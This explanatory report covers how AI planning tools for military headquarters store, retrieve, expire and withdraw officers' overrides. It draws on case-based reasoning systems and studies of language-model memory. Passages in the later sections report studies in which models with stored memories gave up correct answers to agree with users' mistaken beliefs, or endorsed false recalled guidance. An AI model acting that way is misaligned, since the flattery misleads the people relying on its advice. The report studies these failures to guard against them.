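Officers change posts every few years and take much of what they have learned with them. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory see stored guidance as a partial remedy. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) proposes planning software that keeps adapting to feedback from staff, so that a headquarters keeps their expertise after they move on. The software might draw on annotated maps, recordings of planning sessions and reviews written after operations.

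This is a research proposal, and Madison and colleagues acknowledge its gaps. Most existing methods learn from one person or treat feedback from several people as if it came from one. A headquarters that kept guidance through several rotations would collect it from dozens of officers, and some of it would conflict.

Writing knowledge down does not guarantee that anyone uses it. *HICAP* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues, 1999) gives an example from Operation Eastern Exit, an evacuation from Mogadishu. Doctrine requires someone to inspect evacuees before they board military transport, but the planners assigned no ground team to do this, and one evacuee produced a weapon during a helicopter flight.

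Collections of lessons have the same problem. In *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems*, Weber, Aha and colleagues (2000) found more than a dozen American military collections online. One held 908 lessons with 43 fields each, but its search engine did not recognise synonyms. Their interviews suggested that most potential users thought such collections useless. A busy planner had to know where to look, learn the search software and work out how an old lesson applied. Weber and colleagues therefore wanted the planning tool to deliver each lesson when the planner reached the relevant decision.

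Aha, Weber and colleagues tested this idea on simulated evacuations in *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap*. They produced 100 plans using 11 lessons from the Navy's collection and 100 without them, from the same starting conditions. The lessons cut the average length of an operation by 18%, from 39 hours 50 minutes to 32 hours 48 minutes, and reduced casualties among evacuees from 11.5% to 8.7%.

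These results probably overstate the method's benefits. The planner was a program, and the researchers had picked clear, relevant lessons. They also based the software that evaluated the plans on the available lessons, so a plan that followed them was likely to do well. The statistical evidence is also weak. Aha and colleagues call the fall in duration significant at the 10% level, but their figures (t = 1.60 with 99 degrees of freedom) support that only in a one-sided test, which checks for improvement but not harm. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.11. The experiment suggests that a good lesson can help if it arrives in time, but it does not show that a tool can identify good lessons.

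### One override through the whole cycle

Suppose a tool recommends landing a battalion by helicopter on a ridge behind the enemy. The intelligence officer knows that enemy missiles cover the ridge, so the staff override the recommendation and attack on the ground. Reusing that override later takes seven steps.

1. Capture the guidance. The tool saves the staff's choice, the ranking they replaced and their reason, which is that missiles cover the landing zone.
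2. Describe the situation. The tool records features that may matter later, such as the terrain, the ratio of friendly to enemy forces, the enemy's air defence and the time available.
3. Store both together, with the date and the name of the officer responsible.
4. Retrieve the override. In a new operation, the tool compares the current features with the stored ones and brings back whatever is close enough.
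5. Adapt it. The new operation has a different ridge and a different battalion, so the tool or the staff have to restate the guidance, perhaps as a lower rank for any landing within range of enemy missiles.
6. Show it to the operator, with the original reason and its effect on the current ranking.
7. Record the result: whether the officer applied the guidance and, if anyone finds out, how the plan turned out.

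The tool can later compare only the features recorded in the description. If nobody entered the missiles, the tool would have a record of the override but not its cause. It might then link the staff's choice to the ridge or the number of enemy troops, and apply it wherever those appear again.

Adaptation can go wrong even with a simple lesson. One of the Navy lessons in the experiment by Aha and colleagues recommends adding a third to the medical inventory in a tropical climate when the inventory is either the standard size or a third smaller. If the standard is 900 kits and the force has 600, adding a third of what it has gives 800 kits, while adding a third of the standard gives 900. The officer who wrote the lesson presumably knew which was right, but the tool has only the wording, which fits both calculations.

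Weber and colleagues give a clearer example. A planner chooses a commercial airfield as the staging base for an evacuation and adds a task to coordinate with its air traffic controllers. The tool then shows a lesson from an earlier operation, in which military flights overloaded the civilian controllers. It recommends adding one task to assign military controllers and another to transport them to the base. The planner can accept both, accept one or ignore the lesson. This is a good form for stored guidance because it produces visible tasks that anyone can question. A stored override that moves a plan from first place to fourth is harder to notice, so the tool should show the ranking with and without the override.

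The record of results should not count an accepted override as a successful operation. If five staffs in a row accept an old override, some may have done so only because it was already on the screen.

### Judging whether two situations are similar

A common way to measure similarity is to compare two situations feature by feature, score each match from 0 to 1, and take a weighted sum:

similarity = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

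Here m is the match on a feature, w is that feature's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the tool compares the earlier operation, in which missiles covered the ridge, with a new one in which the enemy has no air defence.

| Feature | Weight | Match | Weight × match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Force ratio | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Enemy air defence | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
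| Time available | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.73 |

If the tool retrieves anything that scores at least 0.7, it will retrieve the old override and rate the helicopter landing lower. But the staff rejected the earlier landing because of the missiles, and the new enemy has none. The tool could steer a battalion into an unnecessary ground attack.

The formula can also miss a situation in which the guidance applies. Suppose a third operation takes place in forest instead of open hills, so terrain matches at 0.2, and the force ratio matches at 0.5. The enemy has the same missiles, so air defence matches at 1.0, and time matches at 0.8. The similarity is 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.57, and the tool doesn't retrieve the warning about missiles.

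A situation that matches perfectly on everything except air defence scores 0.8, so the threshold would have to be above 0.8 to exclude it, and the tool would then miss even more situations like the one in the forest. Giving air defence a weight above 0.3 would keep every such mismatch below the current threshold of 0.7, but those weights could be wrong for the next override, which might be about time.

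A better solution is to treat the reason for the override as a condition for showing it. The tool shows the override only if enemy missiles cover the landing zone, however similar the situations are otherwise. It uses the similarity score only to rank the override on the list. This requires the tool to have recorded the reason in a form it can check.

HICAP, the evacuation planning aid that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built, stored standard procedures and past experiences as answers to questions. A planner could apply a standard procedure only if every answer matched the current situation. HICAP ranked past experiences by similarity, and a planner could choose one even if some questions were unanswered or some answers differed. Partial matching is reasonable in HICAP because a person read the past experience and chose it. A tool that applies past overrides without asking a person should require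 every answer to match.

HICAP also handled missing information sensibly. If the planner answered "uncertain" when asked whether any hostile forces stood between the embassy and the evacuees, the best match was a case in which a drone was sent to look. A simple similarity formula tends to hide such a gap. If nobody knows whether the enemy in the new operation has missiles, counting the unknown as a mismatch gives a similarity of 0.73, and counting it as a match gives 0.93. The tool retrieves the override either way, without prompting anyone to find out about the missiles.

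### Past cases with their reasons

In *Rationale-Supported Mixed-Initiative Case-Based Planning*, Veloso, Mulvehill and Cox (1997) applied case-based reasoning to force deployment (deciding which units to send to an operation). They combined ForMAT, which collected plans that people had built and let users search them, with Prodigy/Analogy, an automated planner that stored the reasons for each plan and used them when adapting it. Users of the combined system could specify objectives and link them, so the software could also capture the reasons behind human plans.

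Suppose an old plan sent an air-defence battery to protect a port. If the planner linked the battery to that objective, the software can suggest removing it when the new operation doesn't use a port. Without the link, a planner in a hurry may copy the battery into the new plan even if it isn't needed. Veloso and colleagues say that suggesting similar plans and plausible changes made human planners more efficient.

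A review by Polyak and Tate divides the reasons behind a plan into causality, dependencies and decisions, and argues that planning systems should record them explicitly. In the river crossing, the artillery fires on the town so that engineers can work on the southern bank (causality). The southern plan works only if no enemy reserve is waiting there (dependency). The staff preferred the southern crossing to the northern one because of mines on the town bridge (decision). A new staff needs all three kinds of reason, which the timetable alone does not contain, to judge whether the old plan fits.

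HICAP's cases came from manuals and reports on earlier evacuations. In one example, a drone finds hostile forces between the embassy and the evacuees, and HICAP displays a further question about them. The answer leads to a case from Operation Eastern Exit, in which an escorted convoy gathered scattered evacuees and took them to the embassy. The planner can then add tasks to assign an escort strong enough to deter attack and to bring the evacuees to the embassy. In an early test, HICAP did better than three default strategies, though only on one planning task in two simulated scenarios.

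Someone had to read the reports and write those cases. CABINS, a factory-scheduling system that Kazuo Miyashita and Katia Sycara developed in the 1990s, came closer to learning from overrides. It recorded how a scheduler repaired a faulty schedule and whether the scheduler found the result acceptable, then used those judgements to choose repairs for similar faults. This approach suits preferences that people find hard to state as rules. However, factory schedulers repair many similar schedules, while a brigade may make only a few river crossings from which a planning tool could learn.

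### Rules and recorded assumptions

A rule applies wherever its condition holds, so the tool does not have to find a similar past case. *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Course of Action Analysis* (Barker, Blythe and colleagues, 2003) describes SHAKEN, which let officers write reusable critiques of courses of action. The officer drew a diagram of linked concepts, and the software turned it into formal logic. Some critiques scored a plan on a criterion. For example, one gave credit for good use of terrain if the plan secured a piece of ground less than 50 metres wide. Others changed how much combat power a task required in special circumstances.

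Two retired Army officers, one of them a lieutenant general, worked with SHAKEN for 15 days, including seven days of training. They entered three COAs and 60 pieces of critiquing knowledge. SHAKEN then used one officer's rules to critique a COA on 16 criteria, and the officer compared the result with a critique written by hand. The officer rated SHAKEN's critique positively on 11 criteria and negatively on five. The officers had already refined their rules by making this sort of comparison, so a new COA would have been a harder test.

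The rules were easy to read, including the doubtful ones. A general attack in SHAKEN normally required three times the enemy's combat power, but a special case required only 0.3 times to seize a bridge. If the defenders of the town bridge have a strength of 100, that rule could cut the force required from 300 to 30. The officer who wrote it may have had a lightly guarded bridge in mind, but the rule has no condition about guards, surprise or darkness. A planner can see this in seconds by reading the rule, but not by seeing only that the northern plan has passed its check.

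Officers also made mistakes in logic. One meant to record that not attacking any city was good, but recorded that attacking somewhere other than a city was good. Under the second rule, a plan that attacks both a city and a hill could get credit for the hill. Barker and colleagues found that officers had even more trouble turning words such as "flank" and "overwhelm" into distances and coordinates that the software could use. The researchers estimated that SHAKEN would need a few hundred rules before it showed commanders anything they could not see at a glance.

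Murray, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluating Expert-authored Rules for Military Reasoning*, ran a large experiment on COA critiques written by military experts. They judged the experts' rules by how well the rules critiqued plans and by the quality of their logic, and found both strengths and weaknesses. Both measures are useful because a badly written rule can give the right answer on the plan its author had in mind but fail on another.

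The Strategy Development Assistant, a tool for planning air campaigns, stored the assumptions behind each decision. *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions* explains that the planner could either change an assumption, which updated the recommendations, or override a recommendation directly. In one example, the tool recommended leaving out the defence of shipping against attack from the sea because the enemy had no naval forces in range. A planner who expected enemy ships could correct that assumption. The tool then recorded that the decision depended on the corrected assumption, and could recommend reviewing the decision if later information showed that no ships were coming.

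When the planner instead overrode the tool directly by ticking or clearing a box, control of that item switched from "automatic" to "manual", and only the planner could change it from then on. The tool still showed its own recommendation beside the box, so anyone could see where it differed from the planner's choice. Manual control protected the planner's decision, but unless the planner also corrected the underlying assumption, the tool could not detect when the reason for the override no longer applied.

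The assistant's developers also wanted planners to build a "permanent memory" by saving useful templates for their successors. The templates would help successors more if planners stored assumptions with them, because successors could then check each assumption against their own situation.

### Notes in a language model's prompt

Systems built on language models can store guidance as ordinary text. An early example is MemPrompt, which Aman Madaan, Niket Tandon and colleagues published in 2022. When GPT-3 misunderstood a request, the user could explain what they had meant. MemPrompt stored the explanation and added it to the prompt when a similar request arrived. This let users correct misunderstandings without retraining the model.

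Newer memory systems store much more. *M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, after each task, saves a description, the main milestones, a list of insights, the full sequence of actions, and whether the task succeeded. For a new task, the system retrieves records of two successful tasks and one failed task. One language model uses the old milestones to write new ones, and another adds insights. A third gives a hint only when the model carrying out the task makes an invalid move or gets stuck. Another component removes redundant steps before the system stores the new experience.

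Liu and colleagues tested M-Plan on simulated household chores, online shopping and planning puzzles. With a mid-sized open model, it completed 99.3% of the chores, compared with 94.3% for the best of three other systems, and 52.8% of the planning puzzles, compared with 25.6%. Two of the other systems, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, were memory systems for AI agents from 2025, so M-Plan's advantage probably comes partly from adapting old experience to the new task instead of just inserting it into the prompt.

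This result is hard to apply to a headquarters because a staff can rarely tell as quickly and clearly as in a simulated chore whether an action worked. M-Plan also learns from what its own models did rather than from officers' corrections, so a planning tool that copied the design would need a separate field for what the officer wanted and why.

M-Plan searches its memory by comparing task descriptions. It converts each description into a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction:

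cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Two descriptions can score as very similar even when they mean opposite things. If a tool compares only word counts, "enemy has air defence near crossing" and "enemy has no air defence near crossing" have a cosine similarity of 6 / (√6 × √7), or about 0.93, because they share six words and differ only by the word "no". Modern language models produce much better representations than word counts, but they can still place two such sentences close together because both concern the same subject. A tool should therefore check the facts behind an override separately, even if it finds the note by searching text.

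M-Plan also follows links from the experiences it finds to similar ones. This gives the models more variety, but a military user could receive a note that resembles another note and has little to do with the current operation. The screen should show how the tool found each note.

None of the current military tools discussed earlier, including Scale AI's Donovan, has detailed public documentation of how it stores and reuses operators' feedback. The architecture that Park and colleagues propose runs from battlefield analysis to plan execution but has no store of officers' corrections. A buyer has to ask the vendor what the tool keeps after an override, and should ask to see an actual entry.

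### Changes to weights and model parameters

A tool can also learn from an override by changing the numbers it uses to score plans. Suppose the operations officer at the river chooses plan A without giving a reason, and the tool fits its formula to that choice by raising the weight on effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.72. Another staff later compares two plans, D and E:

| | Effectiveness | Cost | Risk | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.72 |
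|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Plan E | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The tool now recommends plan D instead of plan E, even though plan D has more than twice the risk. Nobody on the second staff asked for this change, and the officer at the first river may not have either, because the real reason for that officer's guidance could have been an enemy reserve on one particular bank.

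The second staff can at least see a weight of 0.72 and ask where it came from. Retraining a model spreads the effect of a correction over millions or billions of parameters, where nobody can find it again. Park and colleagues propose training wargaming models on doctrine, historical combat data and COAs that people have selected through tactical discussion. Such a model could learn good judgement that no officer has managed to write down, but it could also learn a habit that suited one commander, which a later staff would find very hard to detect.

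Liu and colleagues note that training is costly and that the experience stored in a model's parameters ultimately comes from text and records of past tasks. A headquarters that allows retraining should keep those records so that engineers can remove a bad correction and retrain the model.

The four ways of storing guidance give staff different amounts of control over it. The last way has two rows in the table because staff can manage a visible weight much more easily than a model's parameters.

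| Form | Who can read it | Who can correct it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past case with its reasons | Any planner | The staff, by editing the reasons or conditions | The staff, one case at a time, though later plans may already contain parts of it |
| Explicit rule or critique | Any planner, if the tool shows it in plain words | An officer, with help to check the logic | The staff, one rule at a time |
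| Text note for a language model | Any planner | Any planner, though the model may not apply the new wording as intended | The staff, if they can also find any summaries made from it |
| Weight in a scoring formula | Any planner, but the number does not contain the reason | The commander | The commander, if the tool kept the old value |
| Model parameters | Nobody, in any useful sense | Engineers, by training and testing the model again | Engineers, by restoring an earlier version or retraining without the correction |

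The table shows what each form makes possible, but a vendor can still hide the rules or lock the notes, so the contract should specify who has access. For most overrides, a case or a rule with a reason attached is safest, because the officer who inherits it can read and remove it without an engineer.

### What to keep from the river crossing

At the river, the operations officer ranked plan A (the town bridge) above the tool's first choice, plan B (the floating bridge). What the tool should store depends on how the officer made this change.

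If the officer raised B's risk because a patrol had found an enemy reserve on the southern bank, the correction is a local fact. The tool should store it with its data on that bank, where everyone planning nearby can use it. It isn't evidence about floating bridges or southern banks in general, so the tool should not lower the score of either at the next river. The next staff might still benefit from a question, such as "Has anyone checked the far bank for a reserve?" Similarly, mines on the town bridge would become a question about whether anyone has inspected the bridge. A question is often the best way to reuse a local fact elsewhere, because an unnecessary one wastes only a minute and doesn't risk hiding a good plan, as a wrong penalty can.

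A commander who changes a weight is expressing a priority, which may apply only to that mission. For example, the commander may have put more weight on effectiveness because the division needed the crossing by the second morning. When the same commander sets weights again, the tool can show the old weights and the reason for them. It should apply them automatically only if the commander has said they are a standing preference. A new commander should start by reviewing them.

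The tool also has to store who issued each veto and for what purpose, because vetoes with similar wording may apply to different plans. A limit on risk that the brigade commander set for one crossing should apply only to that crossing, but a rule from higher headquarters that protects a hospital or a dam should apply to every plan that could affect it.

If the officer chose plan A without giving a reason, the tool has a precedent that records the situation, both plans and the choice, but not which part of the situation led to the choice. The tool can display this example beside the ranking, since a later officer may find it useful. The example should not change any scores, because any change would rest on a guess about the officer's reason. If many officers in similar situations make the same choice, an analyst should check whether the evaluator leaves out something relevant.

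Rejecting the whole list also creates a precedent, but it concerns the generator more than the evaluator. The rejected plans and whatever the staff built in their place are worth storing. A plan the staff drew by hand, perhaps a crossing further south that the tool never proposed, could become a template for later operations. The staff should note why they needed it, or the next planner may copy a detour that only made sense because of one minefield.

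After the override, the tool can briefly ask the officer whether the reason applies to this place, this mission, or similar situations. If the officer has no time to answer, the tool should choose the narrowest scope that fits. If guidance is applied too narrowly, the next staff may have to learn the same thing again, which weakens the argument about rotation. If it is applied too widely, it changes rankings for people who don't know it exists.

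Someone with more time can widen an override's scope after the operation. Aha and colleagues describe how the Army's lessons centre sent out teams of analysts and doctrine experts to write lessons into doctrine. They note that some lessons are true exceptions and should not become general rules. A similar team could read a brigade's stored overrides, talk to the officers before they rotate, and pick out the few that other brigades should see.

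## Keeping stored guidance correct and open to challenge

Even a carefully chosen override can mislead a later staff. The tool may apply it to the wrong operation, the facts behind it may have changed, or the officer who made it may have been wrong. The staff can catch these problems only if the tool has kept enough information to check for them.

Much of the recent evidence on such mistakes comes from studies of language models with memory. The studies used tasks such as household chores, online shopping and personal advice, and none involved military planning, so they are better evidence of how stored guidance goes wrong than of how often it would do so in a headquarters.

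### What to record with each override

An entry in M-Plan's memory has five fields, and Liu and colleagues do not include an author, a date, an expiry or a condition for its use. A simulated chore may not need them. An officer does, because without them nobody can ask the author a question or tell whether the entry still applies. Suppose the staff who rejected a helicopter landing because of enemy missiles stored their guidance like this:

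| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guidance | Take 0.10 off the score of a helicopter landing |
| Reason | Enemy missiles covered the landing zone |
| Required condition | An enemy weapon that can hit helicopters covers the landing zone |
| Evidence | Drone report, 4 March, 05:40 |
| Author | Brigade intelligence officer |
| Approved by | Brigade commander |
| Applies to | This brigade's helicopter landings |
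| Expires | Missile positions after 48 hours; the general guidance after six months |

The tool can fill in the author and date itself, so the officer mainly has to supply the reason and the condition. Those two fields also do the most to prevent a false match.

### Blocking a false match

The stored landing scored 0.73 for similarity to a later one, above the tool's threshold of 0.7, although the enemy in the later operation had no air defence. Suppose the tool scores the later landing at 0.22 and a ground attack at 0.17. The old guidance subtracts 0.10 from the landing's score, leaving 0.12, so the tool recommends an unnecessary ground attack.

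With the required condition in place, the tool first checks whether an enemy weapon covers the new landing zone. None does, so the tool blocks the guidance and the landing stays first with 0.22. The same check also gives better results in two other operations:

| Operation | Similarity | Does an enemy weapon cover the landing zone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hills, no air defence | 0.73 | No | The tool blocks the guidance |
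| Forest, same missiles as before | 0.57 | Yes | The tool shows the guidance despite the low similarity |
| Open hills, air defence unknown | 0.73 to 0.93 | Unknown | The tool asks the intelligence officer and changes no scores |

An answer of "no" must mean that somebody checked. If the tool treats an empty field as "no", it will block the warning whenever the staff know least about the enemy. The wording of the condition also matters. If the officer had written "enemy missiles", the tool would also block the warning when the enemy had only anti-aircraft guns.

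Staff can spot a false match by comparing the ranking with and without the stored guidance. If the guidance changes a plan's rank and nobody can name a fact about the current operation that justifies the change, the match is probably false. The screen could show "Landing: 0.22, or 0.12 with guidance of 4 March", with the reason underneath.

Raising the similarity threshold is a much cruder remedy. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 500 cases, including 200 in which the stored facts about the user were irrelevant to the question. These facts distorted the median model's answers in 53% of these cases. The rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that caused trouble and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers went wrong.

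They then let the models see only memories above a similarity threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut misuse from 50% to zero on average, but mainly because the models hardly ever used the memories at all: failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having another language model pick the relevant memories was a milder compromise, which cut misuse from 50% to 31% and raised missed uses from 19% to 27%.

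### Guidance that has gone stale

News that makes guidance obsolete often doesn't mention the guidance. Suppose the stored guidance warns against a landing zone because of missile launchers near a ridge. If the launchers can't aim without the enemy's radar vehicles, a report that those vehicles have left by train means the warning no longer holds, even though the report doesn't mention missiles.

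*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 everyday versions of this problem. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers could then ask whether the user still cycles, request a bicycle maintenance plan as if nothing had changed, or request help with the week's commute. The best model handled 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly. Models often found the newer information but failed to act on it, and often accepted an outdated assumption in the question. An officer who asks, "Since missiles cover the ridge, how should we attack on the ground?" could therefore get a competent ground plan without being told that the assumption about the missiles is out of date.

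Chao and colleagues built a prototype that revises related memories when new information arrives. A planning tool could more simply link each entry to the facts in its condition, so that a change to the enemy's radars flags every entry that depends on them. But somebody has to record that the launchers depend on the radars, and people will miss some of these links, so each entry also needs an expiry date.

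How long an entry should last depends on how fast the fact it records changes. A mobile launcher's position may be valid for hours, while a bridge's load limit may be valid until someone damages the bridge or engineers inspect it again. When an entry expires, the tool should stop using it to change scores and present it as a question, such as "Do missiles still cover this area?" Deleting the entry would discard a warning that may still be true.

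*AMA* (2026) describes a memory system that deletes an entry if the user asks, or if the entry conflicts with newer information and has passed a maximum age. An outdated entry that nothing contradicts therefore stays in use until a user asks to delete it. *TEPA* (2026) makes revoking a stale memory an explicit step, which suits a headquarters better because staff could see the step and undo it.

A vendor may also quote a benchmark score for "selective forgetting". One such benchmark gives the model a numbered list in which later facts contradict earlier ones, and tells it to use the newest. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) warns that a low score may or may not show a missing ability, depending on the test's questions and scoring rule. A high score also needs caution, because a program could answer the simpler questions by always taking the last fact on the list. That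 method could fail in a headquarters, where the least informed person may have made the last entry.

### When officers disagree

*FadeMem* (2026) describes a memory system that settles contradictions by age. It multiplies the older entry's strength by:

exp(−ρ × age difference / window)

Here ρ sets how strongly new entries suppress old ones, and the fraction cannot exceed 1. If ρ is 1 and the window is 30 days, a lieutenant's note that contradicts a 30-day-old division order cuts the order's strength by 63%. A patrol report that contradicts one from 12 hours earlier cuts the older report's strength by less than 2%. A headquarters would usually want the opposite, because the order still binds the lieutenant, while the earlier patrol report may be out of date.

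Staff may notice a conflict when the ranking reverses after a shift change, or when the tool retrieves two entries with opposite recommendations. They should first find out whether the officers disagree about a priority or a fact.

When pieces of stored guidance conflict, the tool should rank them by authority. A limit from division overrides a brigade commander's preference, and a later order replaces an earlier one from the same commander on the same subject. A brigade commander may still tighten the division's limit, for example by accepting less risk than division allows.

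The tool should not use military rank to settle questions of fact. If a colonel believes that a bridge can carry tanks but an engineer's inspection found that it can't, the tool should go by the inspection. Where the evidence is unclear, it should keep both claims and show how the options rank under each, so the staff can see whether the disagreement affects the plan.

Averaging the two sides is usually worse. If one officer puts a plan's risk at 0.1, believing the far bank is empty, and another puts it at 0.7, believing a reserve is hiding there, 0.4 describes neither situation. Counting votes can be just as bad if four officers call a landing zone safe but only the fifth has seen the missile report. Madison and colleagues suggest weighting feedback by people's expertise or the quality of their input, but they list as open problems how to handle conflicting feedback and how to pass on critical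 information that only a minority holds.

### Withdrawing a mistaken override

Suppose the missiles near the ridge turn out to have been decoys, but five other staffs have already seen the guidance and chosen ground attacks, and the tool has stored their plans as cases. Deleting the original entry would still leave five precedents for attacking on the ground, all based on one bad report. A tool that learns from its stored cases could then produce the same rule again.

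Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They tested software agents, built on three language models, on simulated chores, shopping and science tasks. Agents that stored the rules and summaries they had drawn from earlier tasks succeeded in 49.0% of new tasks on average. Agents that stored only records of what had happened, and used those records directly, succeeded in 53.5%. The best design succeeded in 59.9%. It also stored only records, but could write fresh guidance for each task and then discard it. In four direct comparisons, discarding the guidance beat storing it by 3 to 28 percentage points.

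These results do not prove that reproducing errors caused the difference. The stored rules were also a model's guesses, whereas an officer can explain the real reason for a decision. For a planning tool, the experiment supports keeping the original facts and the officer's own words more than it supports discarding officers' guidance.

Checking entries before storing them also helps. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared ways of adding to memory for three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini:

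| Agent's task | Fixed memory | Store everything | Store only checked entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about health records | 16.9% correct | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% successful | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Identifying network attacks | 60.3% correct | 60.0% | 63.3% |

When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents tended to copy the stored answer, including its mistakes. The strict check, which stood in for a careful human reviewer, compared each answer with the correct one. A military staff has no list of correct plans, so its checks will be weaker.

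A mistaken override may come to light when later officers keep rejecting it, or when someone finds that all its supporting cases rest on the same report. The staff should then withdraw it as follows:

1. Stop the entry from changing any scores.
2. List every plan that the tool prepared while the entry was in use, and warn staffs who have not yet carried theirs out.
3. Check any templates, rules, summaries or weights that came from those plans.
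4. Keep the entry on file with the correction attached, so that nobody enters the same mistake again.

The list in step 2 exists only if the tool has recorded which guidance it used for each plan. Wang and colleagues kept such links in their own analysis, and the links remained after the original rule was gone. A buyer should ask for the same feature, because adding it later will not recover the missing records.

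### Memories that make the tool agree

A memory can also preserve an officer's mistake and lose the correction. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Recalling Too Well*, using conversations in which a user expressed a plausible but mistaken belief to an AI assistant. They then asked a related question and counted how often a model replaced its correct answer with the user's wrong one.

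On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 did so in 5.7% of cases when it could see the whole conversation. When it saw only what a commercial memory system had stored, the rate was 18.1% with Zep and 41.2% with Mem0. The rate rose much less on science and medical questions, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Bensal and colleagues trace most of the problem to the step that condenses a conversation into short notes, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection.

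Keeping the objection helps. On moral dilemmas, replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides cut the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, while a warning that memories might contain misconceptions cut it only to 26.5%. With Mem0, the rate was 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake during the conversation and 42.1% when the user had not. A planning tool should therefore store any objection and the officer's reply with the override.

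The effect also appears with real users' histories. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students and condensed each student's history into a profile. They asked models for advice on personal conflicts where an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. When models were given a profile, the share of answers that didn't suggest the person was at all at fault rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Because the problem varies by model, buyers should test the model their tool uses.

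In a headquarters, a stored note such as "the commander prefers bold attacks" could make the tool rate a bold attack as more likely to succeed. The preference can properly change how much weight the tool gives each criterion when comparing plans, but it is not evidence of where the enemy is. Staff can check for this error by having the tool estimate a plan's losses and timings with the note and then without it. If the estimates differ, the tool is wrongly treating the preference as evidence.

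An officer might also cite guidance that never existed, such as "We agreed last month never to land on a ridge." *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether models endorse such false memories. A planning tool should respond by showing the stored entry or stating that it has none.

### One commander's habits applied to another

After a change of command, a tool may keep ranking plans by the previous commander's preferences. The staff may not notice, since the rankings look the same as before. Language models can similarly apply one person's information to another. In one group of *PersistBench* cases, the question was about someone in a parallel situation, and models wrongly applied the user's traits to that person 45.1% of the time.

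The tool should attach preferences to a named commander and suspend them at handover until the successor has reviewed them. Standing orders that belong to the post stay in force until someone with the authority cancels them.

A buyer can borrow a test design from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which gives a model the same question with no profile, with the right person's profile and with a very different person's profile. For a planning tool, the staff would run the same problem with no stored preferences, with the present commander's and with the predecessor's. Differences in the ranking should follow from preferences that the staff can read. If the ranking under the present commander's preferences still matches the predecessor's, the old preferences probably remain somewhere else, such as in a template or a retrained model.

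### Patterns an enemy can learn

Guidance that works well tends to recur, and an enemy can learn from the repetition. If a brigade's last six crossings all took place at night after artillery fire on the nearest town, the enemy may treat the next such barrage as a warning and move its reserve to the river. Each of the six plans may have been sensible, so reviewing the plans one at a time won't reveal the pattern.

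The staff can check whether plans have become predictable by showing the last five to officers who play the enemy and asking them to predict the sixth. If the officers do well, the planners should run the generator without its stored guidance and see what else it proposes. They can also choose at random between sound plans with nearly equal scores. If two plans score 0.17 and 0.16, picking each half the time lowers the average score by only 0.005, and the score probably doesn't account for the value of surprise. Vetoes must not be random, because a rule that protects a hospital has to be predictable.

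Someone might also corrupt the memory deliberately, so the tool should limit who can write to it and log every change.

### Why results are weak evidence

Deleting stored guidance that led to poor results can improve an agent, but it can also make the agent worse if the results are judged unreliably. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deleted an entry once the agent had used it several times with poor average results. The agent that identified network attacks improved from 63.3% to 67.7% with a reliable judge of results, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% with a language model as a less reliable judge.

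A headquarters is much closer to having the unreliable judge. Wars are rare, so most guidance will see little use. Suppose some guidance raises the chance of a successful river crossing from 60% to 70%, which any commander would want. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with a standard statistical test, an analyst would need this many crossings with the guidance, and as many again without it:

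(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

No brigade will make 700 crossings, and those it does make will differ in terrain, weather and enemy.

Nobody tries the rejected plan after an override, so its result can't be compared with that of the plan used. If both plans had an 80% chance of working, the override would look successful four times out of five without having helped. A good override can also be followed by a defeat, if the rejected plan would have led to a worse one.

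Exercises supply more results, but which choices succeed in them depends on how the simulation works. The simulation in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment did not fully model weather. A tool that learned from such results could store the lesson that infrared-guided weapons are reliable and apply it under heavy cloud.

Reviewers can still learn from the parts of a result they can check. They may be able to find out whether there were missiles near the ridge, whether the tool applied the guidance under the right condition, and whether an officer had already objected to it. They should judge the reasoning before they hear how the battle went, because a victory makes a weak reason look better. Results are more useful for things that happen often and can be measured, such as how long a convoy takes on a familiar road. A tool can reasonably update those estimates from experience, provided it keeps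 the old values.

### Shared or personal, automatic or on request

A shared staff memory keeps knowledge in the headquarters when officers leave, and lets a specialist correct an entry that everyone uses. But a mistake in it also spreads to everyone, and it can mix conflicting preferences from different people. A mistake in a personal memory affects only one officer's work, but the headquarters loses that memory when the officer leaves, and colleagues have little chance to challenge what it contains.

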